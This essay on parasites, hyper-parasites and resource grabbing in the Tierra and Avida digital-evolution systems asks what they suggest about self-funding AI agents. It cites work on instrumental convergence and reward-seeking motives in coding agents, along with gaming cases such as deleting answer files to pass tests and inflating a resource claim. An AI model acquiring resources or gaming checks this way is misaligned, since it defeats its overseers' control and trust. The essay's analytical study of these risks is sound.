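# Parasitism and resource grabbing in digital evolution, and what they suggest about self-funding AI agents

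## How programs evolve, and what counts as taking resources

Digital evolution is the study of evolution inside computers. Researchers take programs that can copy themselves, introduce occasional small copying errors, and leave the copies to compete for processor time, memory or simulated energy. Biologists use these experiments to test ideas about natural evolution, and engineers use related methods to design robots, lenses and software. Since the early 1990s, the experiments have also produced programs that lived off other programs, exploited faults in their environment, or used resources nobody had meant to provide. In Tierra, a system built by the biologist Thomas Ray, some programs reproduced by running other programs' copying code.

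Some AI agents have to earn the money that pays for their own computing, and one worry is that this pressure will push them to acquire resources, as it seems to have pushed the evolved programs. A separate thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. How far the old experiments support the worry about self-funding agents depends on why programs took resources in each experiment.

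### Programs that copy themselves

A digital organism is a list of instructions that, when a computer executes them, copies itself elsewhere in memory. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes how this works in Avida, a widely used research platform. The organism copies itself one instruction at a time, and the experimenter can make the copying unreliable, so that a random instruction sometimes replaces the correct one. Most such errors harm the copy, but occasionally one makes it reproduce faster.

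The organism runs on a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a computer and has its own instruction set. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992), gave two main reasons for not running organisms directly on the computer's hardware. Code evolving on a real machine might become a virus that is hard to eradicate, whereas inside a virtual machine it is only data. Also, almost any random change breaks a program written in ordinary machine code, and a purpose-built language can tolerate more of these changes. The virtual machine and the rules that hand out time, memory or energy make up the host environment. The soup is the shared memory or population in which the copying happens.

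The term "self-copying" overstates what a digital organism does alone. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that the virtual machine does much of the construction by allocating memory, decoding instructions, scheduling programs and supplying the command that splits parent from offspring. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) likens its own replicators to viruses because they rely on their environment for execution, much as a virus relies on its host cell's machinery. Every digital organism therefore depends on services that someone else designed, and the design of those services determines much of what one program can take from another.

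### Selection with nobody choosing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation, and differential fitness, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. Copying errors produce variation, and a shortage of room is enough to produce differential fitness.

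Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, tried this with a simple setup. Each program trained a small neural network to reproduce the program's own source code. When the network succeeded, the program launched two offspring with slightly altered settings, such as how fast the network learned. The computer had room for 16 programs, and if a new one appeared when it was full, a monitor killed the oldest. Although the setup didn't measure or reward speed, the average time to make a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41 over 500 programs, because slow programs risked being killed before they finished. Only a few numerical settings could mutate, and none of them let one program interfere with another's code, so there was little chance for unexpected behavior to evolve.

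Programs in a soup evolve by natural selection. The ones that get copied most spread, with no score set from outside. The first self-copying program does not have to be written by hand. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, found that self-copying programs tend to arise from random code in an environment without any explicit measure of fitness.

### Breeding to a score, and planning

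Engineers usually want a particular result, so they write a built-in score, called a "fitness function", and the software copies the candidates that score best. Lehman and colleagues compare this with horse breeding. To get a robot that walks, the experimenter might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls. The candidates don't need to be able to copy themselves, because the simulator copies them. Ray thought a built-in score was a severe limit, because organisms bred to it "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

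Training present-day AI is closer to breeding than to a soup. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent on a training objective as the most salient selection pressure on the most powerful systems. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers, step by step, in whatever direction improves its score. Some experiments mix the two. Avida's organisms copy themselves, but they get extra processor time by completing calculations chosen by the experimenter. The programs in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) have to evolve their own means of copying while under pressure from the environment to solve problems.

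An agent that plans differs from evolution because it can compare options before acting. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes processes that try many options and keep the good ones from controllers, such as a guided missile, that get only one path and have to make it a good one. A chess program does both, comparing many moves internally and then playing one. Evolution has no such internal stage, so its failed options are actual programs that ran and died out.

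Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw a related distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't optimize for anything. By their definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A simple parasite in a soup is not an optimizer in this sense. It takes processor time because its ancestors left more copies by doing so, and it need not represent processor time as something valuable. Humans are optimizers, and their plans can work against what evolution selected for, as when people plan not to have children.

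### Why the evidence does not transfer by itself

In a soup, a theft that takes several instructions has to arise through copying errors, and the intermediate versions have to survive. A planner can work out the whole theft in advance, even one that no predecessor ever tried. A soup in which no program steals is therefore only weak evidence that planners won't steal. Theft in a soup is also weak evidence that planners will steal, because a planner may foresee the consequences of being caught or have a goal that rules theft out.

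Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and satisfying an automated judge. Three different sets of motives could earn it the highest scores. The agent might seek the reward itself, it might have a long-term goal and seek high scores as a way to gain influence, or it might have a combination of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Because training scores the behaviour, it cannot by itself distinguish these motives, though they could lead to very different conduct later.

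Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2024), argue that AI under human control resembles a domesticated species, though they accept that systems "going feral" and reproducing without supervision could pose a grave danger. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that nothing in AI's development would produce a desire for control, because the drive to acquire resources comes from natural selection, whereas AI is selected for being useful.

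That last step needs more support, because developers can select only for usefulness as they measure it, and searches that optimize a score have often raised it in ways nobody wanted. People may also lose some control over selection. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people will decide, at least initially, which AI systems receive computing resources and hence which lineages grow. An agent that buys its own computing resources takes part of that decision away from its developers.

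In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues report that Boudry agrees uncontrolled evolution is dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. They respond by invoking the precautionary principle. Even if they are right about the timing, the pace of change in a soup would be a poor guide to how fast AI would evolve. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in its announcement of their paper that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

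### Ten time slices

The host environment's allocation rule divides processor time or energy among the programs in a soup. This rule strongly affects whether a program benefits from taking resources.

Suppose two programs share ten time slices per round. Program A is short and needs two slices to copy itself, while program B is longer and needs three. Suppose also that a copying error can turn an idle instruction into a "grab", which uses one slice to run and transfers two slices from the other program.

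| Rule and behaviour | Slices left for copying, A / B | Copies per round, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, nobody grabs | 5 / 5 | 2.5 / 1.67 |
| Shares in proportion to length, nobody grabs | 4 / 6 | 2 / 2 |
| Equal shares, B grabs | 3 / 6 | 1.5 / 2 |
| Equal shares, both grab | 4 / 4 | 2 / 1.33 |
| Equal shares, B grabs but slices cannot move | 5 / 4 | 2.5 / 1.33 |
| Eight slices go to a program that can add; only B can | 2 / 8 | 1 / 2.67 |

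When programs get equal shares of slices, A spreads faster because it is shorter and needs fewer slices per copy. Allocating slices in proportion to length removes that advantage. If slices can move between programs, grabbing lets B win, even though it uses one slice in ten to grab. If A also acquires the grab instruction, it regains its original lead of three copies to B's two, but the pair now wastes two slices a round. Neither can stop grabbing on its own without doing worse against the other. If the host environment stops slices from moving, the instruction is useless and selection tends to remove it. Rewarding programs for doing sums shifts the outcome in favour of the longer program that can do them.

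Real systems have the same kind of setting. Ray's system let the experimenter make a program's time slice depend on its length, and a constant slice favoured small programs. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) made speed depend on energy. When two programs meet, each one's chance of executing the next instruction equals its share of their combined energy. A program with three-quarters of the energy executes about three of every four instructions, so stealing energy makes a program faster as well as helping it survive.

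### Forms of taking

A program grabs resources when it gains what it needs to run or copy itself, either at another program's expense or by a path the designers did not intend. The definition must exclude ordinary competition, because every new copy in a full soup displaces an old one. If that displacement counted, Schmidgall's fast learners would be grabbing resources just by learning quickly.

Parasitism means using another program's code, processor time or energy to reproduce. Programs can also exploit flaws in the host environment, where it doesn't work as its designers intended. Lehman and colleagues recount that in 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt tried to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded zero force and gave them a perfect score for a gentle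 landing.

A program may instead find an unintended source of energy, time or score while the machinery works as written. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, provides two examples. When experimenters capped processor use, it produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count towards the cap. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring test then gave full marks to that candidate and its peers. Score counts as a resource because it leads to more copies in a scored search, as processor time does in a soup. It can be hard to tell a flaw from an unintended source, for instance when a bug in simulated physics provides free energy.

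What a program takes from its neighbour matters as much as how it takes it. A neighbour whose copying code is run by another program still has that code afterwards, but it cannot get back processor time that another program has used. Tierra's parasites only borrow code, and Fortuna and colleagues call them "cheaters", although Ray called them parasites. Avida's parasites run on processor cycles stolen from their hosts, so selection favours resistance among the hosts' descendants. Programs can also lose memory to others. Jha and colleagues label a program "cooperative" if it does not steal energy, but add that even these programs reproduce by overwriting others, so a low rate of energy theft in their soup does not mean that programs do little harm.

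### Four questions for each experiment

Comparing such varied experiments requires knowing what was scarce, what the designers left unprotected, what the process selected for, and what kept programs from taking more.

We can tell what programs had to gain by looking at which resources were scarce. In Schmidgall's experiment, memory was scarce in the sense that there were only 16 places, and the programs evolved to fill them sooner. If energy had been scarce and possible to steal, a different trait might have been advantageous.

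Protection matters because programs can evolve only the interactions that their world permits. Taylor (2014) makes this point in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* about Tierra, whose language let a program search for, read and execute its neighbours' code. This made parasitism possible, but many other conceivable relationships could not evolve. When parasites do evolve, the result therefore depends partly on what the designer allowed, and it shouldn't be read as a law about all competing programs.

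The process may have selected for speed of copying, a built-in score, or some mixture of the two. The GenProg programs that slept forever show that the experimenter's stated aim is an unreliable guide to what was selected.

Parasites can run out of hosts, theft can waste more than it yields, and victims can evolve defences, all of which limit how much programs take. Sometimes the only limit is an experimenter who notices the problem and changes the rules, as the GenProg team did with its sleeping programs and deleted files.

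## Tierra: parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code

Parasites appeared in the earliest known experiments in digital evolution. In 1953 the Italian-Norwegian scientist Nils Barricelli began evolving populations of numbers on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Taylor and Bianchi (2026), in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, call his 1954 report the first publication, to their knowledge, to describe experiments in computational evolution. Barricelli's world was a row of squares, some of them holding whole numbers, and the computer worked out each new row from the last. The number 5 moved five squares to the right and −3 moved three to the left. A number made an extra copy of itself only when it landed beneath a different number, so no number could multiply on its own, and the numbers soon formed groups that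 reproduced together. Barricelli's *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* describes one group that died out when alone but reproduced normally beside a second group, which gradually disappeared. He found parasitism very common and a serious nuisance, because runs often ended with a parasite destroying its hosts and then dying out.

### The soup and its rules

Ray, who had studied tropical rain forests for fifteen years, found no earlier attempts to evolve self-copying programs. Parasites evolved in Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990, the first time he let a self-copying program run freely. In *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), Ray recalls that he had expected to spend years improving Tierra before it produced much. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives the technical account.

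Tierra's soup was a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray placed a single program in it, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. He had written it to debug the simulator. Each program had its own virtual processor, and a routine called the slicer let each one run in turn for a short time. After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 copies filled 80 per cent of the soup.

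From then on a second routine, the reaper, made room by removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom. A program that caused an error could move up a place, and one that succeeded at either of two difficult instructions could move down. Faulty programs therefore tended to die young, while sound ones lasted longer but still became more likely to die as they aged. Variation came mainly from copying errors, which flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or one error in every 12 to 31 offspring for the ancestor.

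The virtual machine contained the programs and made their code less fragile. Ray could also move it to new hardware, whereas organisms written for a real processor would have become obsolete when that processor did. Fragility was the objection he heard most from other researchers. When he visited the artificial life group at Los Alamos and Santa Fe in 1989, most of its members told him that randomly mutated programs would only ever be junk.

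Ray responded by designing a language with just 32 instructions, none of which contained a number. By his reckoning, mutation could produce about four billion (2³²) different instructions on a processor with 32-bit instructions. He also removed numerical addresses, since a small change to one would send a program to the wrong place. Two of Tierra's instructions do nothing when executed, and programs use them as the digits 0 and 1 to build markers. A jump followed by 0011 sends the processor to the nearest 1100, the complementary pattern. Ray took the idea from biology, where molecules find each other by matching shapes. The system searches outward from the jump in both directions, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions, and can continue past the edge of the program that started the search.

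Ray wrote that the operating system and instruction set would "determine the topology of possible interactions" between programs. The operating system gave each program the sole right to write in its own block of memory and in a second block where it could build an offspring. Ray wanted this protection because structures in some earlier simulations had demolished each other on contact. But any program could still read and execute another's code, which made parasitism possible. Avida later removed this access by giving each organism private memory.

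### One flipped bit

The ancestor first measures its length by searching backwards for the marker 1111 at its beginning and forwards for 1110 at its end, then subtracting one address from the other. It allocates a block of memory of that length and calls its copy procedure, a separate stretch of code that begins with the marker 1100. The procedure copies the program one instruction at a time and returns control. The program then splits off its offspring and starts on another.

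If we number the instructions from zero, instruction 42 is the third digit of the copy procedure's marker. Ray traced what happens when an error flips one bit there:

1. The marker changes from 1100 to 1110, which is the pattern that marks the end of the program.
2. When the mutant measures itself, it reaches this false end marker before the real one and calculates its length as 45.
3. It requests a block of 45 instructions, and only instructions 0 to 44 go into the offspring.
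4. Nearly all of the copy procedure lies beyond that point, so the offspring cannot copy itself unaided.
5. When the offspring calls the copy procedure, the search finds no 1100 in its own code and carries on into the surrounding memory. If a neighbour's copy procedure is within range, the offspring's processor jumps there and runs it.

The mutant parent needs a neighbour too, because it has lost the marker its own call searches for. The offspring inherits the false end marker, which is now in the right place, so it measures itself correctly and its descendants are also 45 instructions long.

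The borrowed procedure copies the program whose location and length are in the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working with. When the parasite's processor runs the procedure, its registers hold the parasite's location and length, so it copies the parasite. The copying uses the parasite's own time slices, while the host's processor carries on with the host's work. According to Ray, the host suffers only because it now has a competitor.

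The parasite has a large advantage when all programs get equal time slices. The ancestor executes ten instructions for each one it copies, so leaving out 35 instructions saves about 350 of the 813 steps in a routine copy. At that rate, a parasite makes about seven copies in the time the ancestor makes four, but it can't copy itself unless a host is in range.

Ray reports that parasites typically emerged within the first few million executed instructions. They appeared this quickly mainly because the environment already let programs run their neighbours' copying code, so a single copying error was enough to produce a parasite.

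### From borrowed code to captured processor time

Some hosts became resistant to parasites. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two copies of a resistant 79-instruction program, and it reproduced for a while before dying out. When he repeated the test with the ancestor in place of the resistant hosts, the parasite and host coexisted indefinitely. In freely evolving soups, 79-instruction programs sometimes dominated for long periods, while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

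Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions could invade the resistant hosts. It was a direct descendant of the original parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven others whose origin Ray could not identify. None of the fourteen other 51-instruction types he tested could invade the same resistant host. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, explains that parasites could get round the hosts' immunity by measuring themselves again before every copy. This would restore the correct location and length to their registers, even if running a host's code had altered them.

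Other hosts went beyond resistance and became what Ray called hyper-parasites. His example is 80 instructions long and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them. Two changes let it take over a parasite's processor. Its copy procedure jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the program that called it. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after each copy, which writes its own location and length into the registers of whatever processor is running the code. A parasite that calls this procedure gets one copy of itself, and from then on its processor copies the hyper-parasite instead.

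The original parasite only borrowed code, but the hyper-parasite took processor time, which did much more damage. Ray similarly describes parasites as using other programs' information and hyper-parasites as using their energy. Hyper-parasites could reproduce without parasites, so when they drove the parasites to extinction, they lost only the extra processor time.

Tierra had no instruction for transferring time from one program to another. The slicer continued to give the parasite its normal share, and the hyper-parasite changed only what the parasite's processor did with it. Preventing programs from moving time slices was therefore not enough to protect them, because a program could lose control of its processor while running another program's code. A hyper-parasite could exploit only programs that ran their neighbours' code.

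With the parasites gone, the soup filled with closely related hyper-parasites. A 61-instruction form evolved among them that could reproduce only in groups, and Ray called such forms social. When this form has to measure itself again, it jumps to a marker at the end of a program rather than the beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour, and the processor continues into the start of the program that jumped. Without such a neighbour, the attempt fails.

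Ray suggested that the benefit of being social was smaller size, since the social programs were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. Part of the reduction came from cutting their markers from four binary digits to three. That left only eight possible markers, and catching each other's jumps helped the programs manage with so few.

The arrangement was vulnerable because each program's processor briefly ran a neighbour's code on every cycle. A 27-instruction program exploited this by sitting between two social programs. A processor passing from one to the other ran the intruder's code first, which loaded the intruder's location and length into the processor's registers. The code then returned control to the social program just after the step where it measured itself, so nothing corrected the registers and the processor copied the intruder. Ray called these programs cheaters. Like the hyper-parasites,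 they took processor time, but from programs that had not used borrowed code to exploit others.

Ray's 1993 essay describes hosts tricking their parasites and a cheat betraying relatives that have come to trust each other. The language of trust and deception makes the sequence easy to remember, but these programs are a few dozen instructions long, and the supposed deception consists only of overwriting two registers.

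The sequence, which took place over about a billion executed instructions, also varied between runs. In his 1994 summary, Ray wrote that immunity evolved "in some runs" and that hosts "sometimes" became hyper-parasites. Only the first parasites seem to have been close to inevitable in this soup.

### How parasites and hosts coexisted

Tierra's original parasites did not destroy their hosts, though Barricelli's often did. To study how parasites and hosts interacted, Ray set the mutation rate to zero, but the programs kept evolving. Parasites made copying errors that moved pieces of code between programs, probably because they could not distinguish living code from the dead code that the reaper left in memory. To stop this evolution, Ray had to add a rule that offspring must match their parents.

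Under these conditions the two populations rose and fell in turn. Parasites multiplied while hosts were plentiful. Once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copy procedure within range. Their failed calls counted as errors, which moved them up the reaper's queue. As the parasites died off, the hosts recovered. Biologists call this pattern a Lotka–Volterra cycle, after the equations that describe similar swings in predator and prey populations.

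Dependence on intact hosts limited the parasites. Memory protection also limited them, since a parasite could crowd its hosts but could not overwrite them while they lived. Hyper-parasites didn't depend on their victims, so they could eliminate them without harming themselves.

Ray also tested how a parasite affected diversity. He started a soup with hosts of twenty different lengths and ran it for 30 million instructions, after which only the eight shortest remained. When he ran the same community with the 45-instruction parasite added, hosts of 15 lengths survived, along with the parasite.

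Ray compared this to the effect of a keystone species, whose presence allows many others to persist. A predator, for example, can hold back a species that would otherwise crowd out the rest. Parasites may have done something similar in Tierra, since they reproduce only near hosts and would be most numerous where hosts were densest. But Ray reports a single pair of runs and doesn't test the mechanism, so the result shows that a parasite can preserve diversity but doesn't show that it usually will.

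Competition removed some programs even without parasites. In Ray's two-way trials, programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle, but a 93-instruction program died out against the 79-instruction one after about six million executed instructions. One 89-instruction program died out in under a million. It was only slightly longer than its rival, but it needed about 40 per cent more steps than normal to copy itself.

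### Thrift under one rule, growth under another

All of these ecological experiments used soups that favoured short programs. Ray could change that, because the slicer gave each program a time slice proportional to the program's length raised to a power he chose.

If a program has length L and the power is p, it receives a slice proportional to L^p and needs a number of steps roughly proportional to L to copy itself. The number of copies it makes per round is therefore roughly proportional to L^p divided by L, or L^(p−1). When p is 0, programs get equal shares, as in the earlier ten-slice example, and when p is 1, they get shares in proportion to length. When p is 2, a program twice as long reproduces about twice as fast.

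| Power p | What the rule favours | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Short programs | Many small parasites; in some runs, self-sufficient programs of 22 to 30 instructions |
| Exactly 1 | Neither | Lengths in the eighties for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, then a sudden move to between about 400 and 800 |
| Above 1 | Long programs | Steady growth, usually levelling off in the upper hundreds; in one run, more than 23,000 instructions |

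In a soup of the usual size, a program of 23,000 instructions would occupy more than a third of the memory. The programs grew under a rule that rewarded length, so their growth isn't good evidence of a drive to expand. Under the opposite rule, programs descended from the same ancestor shrank to a quarter of its length. The sudden growth under the neutral rule is harder to explain, and Ray didn't suggest a reason for it.

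Growth also carried a risk, because longer programs suffer more errors per copy and Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged. At his usual rates, a program of 1,000 instructions would pick up an error in every copy, or at best in every second or third. Two communities died out shortly after their dominant programs had grown from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. One of them ended with a few programs that could still reproduce, but whose offspring were sterile.

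Where the rule favoured short programs, they became much more efficient. The ancestor needed 839 steps to make its first copy, and the best 22-instruction program needed 146, a 5.75-fold improvement. According to Ray's 1994 paper, this took a night of computing and more than 1,500 generations. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, apparently because no small change could improve the programs further.

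The 22-instruction program copied itself without help, and it was shorter than either the original parasite or the cheater. The same shortage of processor time could therefore favour either borrowing code or needing less of it. A parasite gains more by leaving out the copy procedure when its hosts' version is long, as the ancestor's was, than when that version has already been cut to a minimum.

Some programs saved time by adding code to their copying loop. In the ancestor, each pass of this loop copied one instruction, updated the counters, checked whether the copying had finished and jumped back to the start. Programmers often speed up such a loop by "unrolling" it, which means repeating the useful work several times in each pass so that the program checks and jumps less often. The same technique evolved in Tierra. After a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray examined a program that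 copied three instructions on each pass. Each pass took 18 steps, or six per instruction copied, compared with ten in the ancestor.

The same program got more processor time than the rule was meant to give it. In this run, each program's time slice equalled the size of its memory block, which should have made length irrelevant. The program was 36 instructions long, but it doubled the result when it measured itself and allocated a block of 72. It therefore received twice the processor time meant for a program of its length, although half of the block held none of its code.

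The doubled measurement also threw off the count that told the program when to stop copying. The program corrected for this with extra counting steps, which raised the number of steps needed to copy each instruction from five to six. Even so, the doubled measurement let it reproduce faster. If we count only the copying steps, a version that measured itself correctly would get 36 steps per round and need 180 for a copy, so it would make one copy every five rounds. The version with the doubled measurement got 72 steps per round and needed 216, so it made one every three.

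The program gained at its neighbours' expense without using their code. Ray wanted to compensate programs for the length of their code, but the slicer measured the size of the block, so a program could gain time by claiming space it left empty. Had the slicer counted only the instructions that a parent copied into its offspring, the empty space would have brought no extra time. This may be a more useful precedent than the famous parasites for AI agents that must pay for their computing, since it requires only a resource that is allocated by a flawed measure.

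### More processors and more machines

In later versions of Tierra, Ray added instructions for starting and stopping extra processes, so that one program could run on several virtual processors at once. He began with an ancestor that split its copying between two processors. Its descendants evolved to use four, and eventually some used sixteen, the most the system allowed. They divided the copying evenly, even when the length of the code being copied was not a multiple of the number of processors. Ray treats this as a gain in efficiency and doesn't report whether it left other programs with less. Still, selection increased the use of an available resource up to the limit he had set, and there was no sign that the increase would have stopped there without the limit.

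Ray also planned to extend the soup across the internet, a project that became known as Network Tierra. Volunteers would run Tierra as a low-priority background task on thousands of connected machines, donating spare processor time. He thought of it as a nature reserve for digital organisms and hoped a larger and more varied environment would lead to more complex programs. The virtual machine, which he described as "effectively a containment facility", would still separate the programs from the computers that hosted them.

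Ray's 1994 paper sets out this plan and has no results from the network, but the allocation rule suggests what selection would favour. A background task runs faster on an idle machine than on a busy one, so programs that could sense the difference and move towards idle machines would tend to leave more copies. In a sense, this would be a search for computing power. It would not by itself be resource grabbing, because the machines' owners had offered the idle time, though programs arriving in large numbers could still crowd out the ones already there.

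## Avida: parasites, paid computation and organisms that behaved differently when tested

Avida grew out of an attempt to make Tierra's programs do arithmetic. In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami began monitoring the numbers that Tierra's programs read and wrote, and he gave extra processor time to any program that output the sum of two inputs. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that this bonus helped a program as long as it exceeded the time needed to compute the sum, because the program could use the rest to copy itself. Some simple calculations evolved, but Tierra was awkward for controlled experiments. In 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami to build a new system, Avida.

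### Private memory, shared processor time

Like Tierra's programs, Avida's organisms navigate their code by searching for markers. But each organism searches only its own memory, and by default it cannot read or write another's code. In Avida, the single flipped bit that produced Tierra's first parasite would therefore produce only a program that cannot reproduce.

Avida's organisms still compete for space. The world has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism, and an offspring that lands in an occupied cell kills the occupant. A number called merit determines how fast each organism runs, so one with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period.

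Experimenters can raise the merit of organisms that perform chosen calculations. The software checks only whether the output is correct for the inputs, not how the organism produced it. The raise takes effect when the organism divides, and both parent and offspring then run at the new speed. Ofria and Wilke give two reasons for this delay. It puts young and old organisms on an equal footing, and it prevents a kind of resource grabbing that Avida's designers had foreseen. If the raise were immediate, mutants that calculate but never divide could absorb the processor time and shut down copying in the whole population.

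### What a calculation was worth

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used these rewards to study how complicated abilities evolve. They rewarded nine logic functions, each of which operates digit by digit on one or two strings of 32 binary digits. Avida's language has an instruction for only one logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build the other functions out of NANDs.

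Performing a function that needs at least n NANDs multiplied an organism's speed by 2ⁿ. The simplest function, NOT, needs one NAND and doubled the speed. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), gives 1 wherever the two inputs agree, needs five NANDs and multiplied the speed by 32. Organisms got no reward for an output with even one wrong digit, and were rewarded for each function only once in their lives. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine functions ran 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

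An organism's copying rate is its speed divided by the number of steps it needs to make a copy. The ancestor in this experiment had 50 instructions and needed 189 steps. Only 15 of the instructions were needed for copying, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for new functions. The table below assumes the program stays 50 instructions long, and the numbers of extra steps are invented for illustration.

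| Program | Steps per copy | Speed | Copying rate, ancestor = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 189 | 1 | 1 |
| Performs NOT, 10 extra steps | 199 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Performs AND, 20 extra steps | 209 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Performs EQU, 189 extra steps | 378 | 32 | 16 |

An organism that performed EQU would copy itself sixteen times as fast as the ancestor, even if EQU doubled the work of copying.

The rewards changed how Avida divided processor time without adding to the total. In each unit of time, called an update, the system executed an average of 30 instructions per organism, or 108,000 for a full population of 3,600. Suppose all the organisms are the same length, and one performs EQU while the rest perform no rewarded tasks. That organism gets about 952 instructions per update, and each of the others gets 29.7 instead of 30. Once its descendants have filled the world, every organism gets 30 again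 and has to use some of them on EQU. Each gain slows the other organisms slightly, but this is ordinary competition rather than resource grabbing.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more in which only EQU was rewarded, and it evolved in none of them. Yet these populations tried more different programs, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million in the first set, because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster.

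The simpler functions mattered because EQU reused their parts. In one population that the researchers traced, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 destroyed the function. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. But no single simpler function was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

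Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they occurred. In the population traced in detail, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its copying rate by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this version of the program. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism lost the ability.

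Scarcity seems to have helped EQU evolve. According to a 2005 Discover article, Ofria repeated the experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that organisms worked on, and EQU evolved in every trial, in about a fifth of the time. He suspected this was because several types of organism now coexisted, whereas a single type had previously taken over.

In these experiments, selection for processor time produced useful computation. Organisms could gain time by calculating, but could not take it from a neighbour's processor. EQU did not evolve when simpler functions went unrewarded, which also suggests that a method of theft requiring many instructions would rarely evolve, unlike the parasites in Tierra, which could arise from a single mutation.

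### Parasites that ran inside their hosts

Experimenters can let organisms in Avida steal processor time by adding an instruction called "inject". An organism that executes it places its offspring in another organism's memory, where the offspring runs on the host's processor time. Tierra's original parasites ran on their own processor time.

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, used such parasites to test whether they drive hosts to become more complex. Hosts needed a resource to reproduce and could get it by performing any of the nine logic functions. The harder functions brought no more of it than the easy ones. An earlier paper, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, describes how infection works:

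1. A parasite copies its own code and executes the inject instruction.
2. The system picks a cell at random.
3. The attempt fails if the cell is empty, if the organism there already has a parasite, or if parasite and host have no logic function in common.
4. Otherwise the new parasite starts running inside the host and takes a share of its processor cycles.

In the 2014 experiments this share was 80 per cent. Out of every 30 cycles, the parasite got 24 and the host six, so the host took five times as long to do anything, including copy itself. The host could escape only by switching to a logic function that the parasites lacked. If it gave up logic functions altogether, it would get no resource and leave no offspring. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria compare this to a virus that infects bacteria by attaching to the surface structures the bacteria use to take in food.

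The 2014 study compared 50 populations of hosts evolving with parasites and 50 evolving without them. Every population began with a host that could perform only NOT. In the first group, the researchers added 400 parasites, also limited to NOT, after 2,000 updates. Each run lasted 500,000 updates. The researchers measured complexity by counting the NANDs needed for each host's hardest function and averaging the result over the population.

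Complexity rose in both groups, but much faster and further with parasites. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. In the 2003 experiment, hard functions evolved because organisms could build on simpler ones that were also rewarded. In this experiment, hosts got no extra reward for harder functions, but they could gain by performing one that the parasites had not yet acquired.

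This does not fully explain why complexity kept rising. Performing a hard function does not generally protect a host from parasites that perform easy ones, since one shared function is enough for infection. Hosts could therefore have switched back and forth between two easy functions, with parasites adapting after each switch. Zaman and colleagues found that parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. The parasites kept functions that had worked against earlier hosts, so hosts gained little safety by returning to an old function. Zaman and colleagues call this a population-level "memory", though it consists only of abilities that parasites had not lost.

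To test this explanation, they ran a version with no evolving populations. They took one host, found a mutant of it that resisted the current parasite, then found a mutant parasite that could infect the new host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This removed most of the advantage of keeping old functions, and the hosts ended up no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites.

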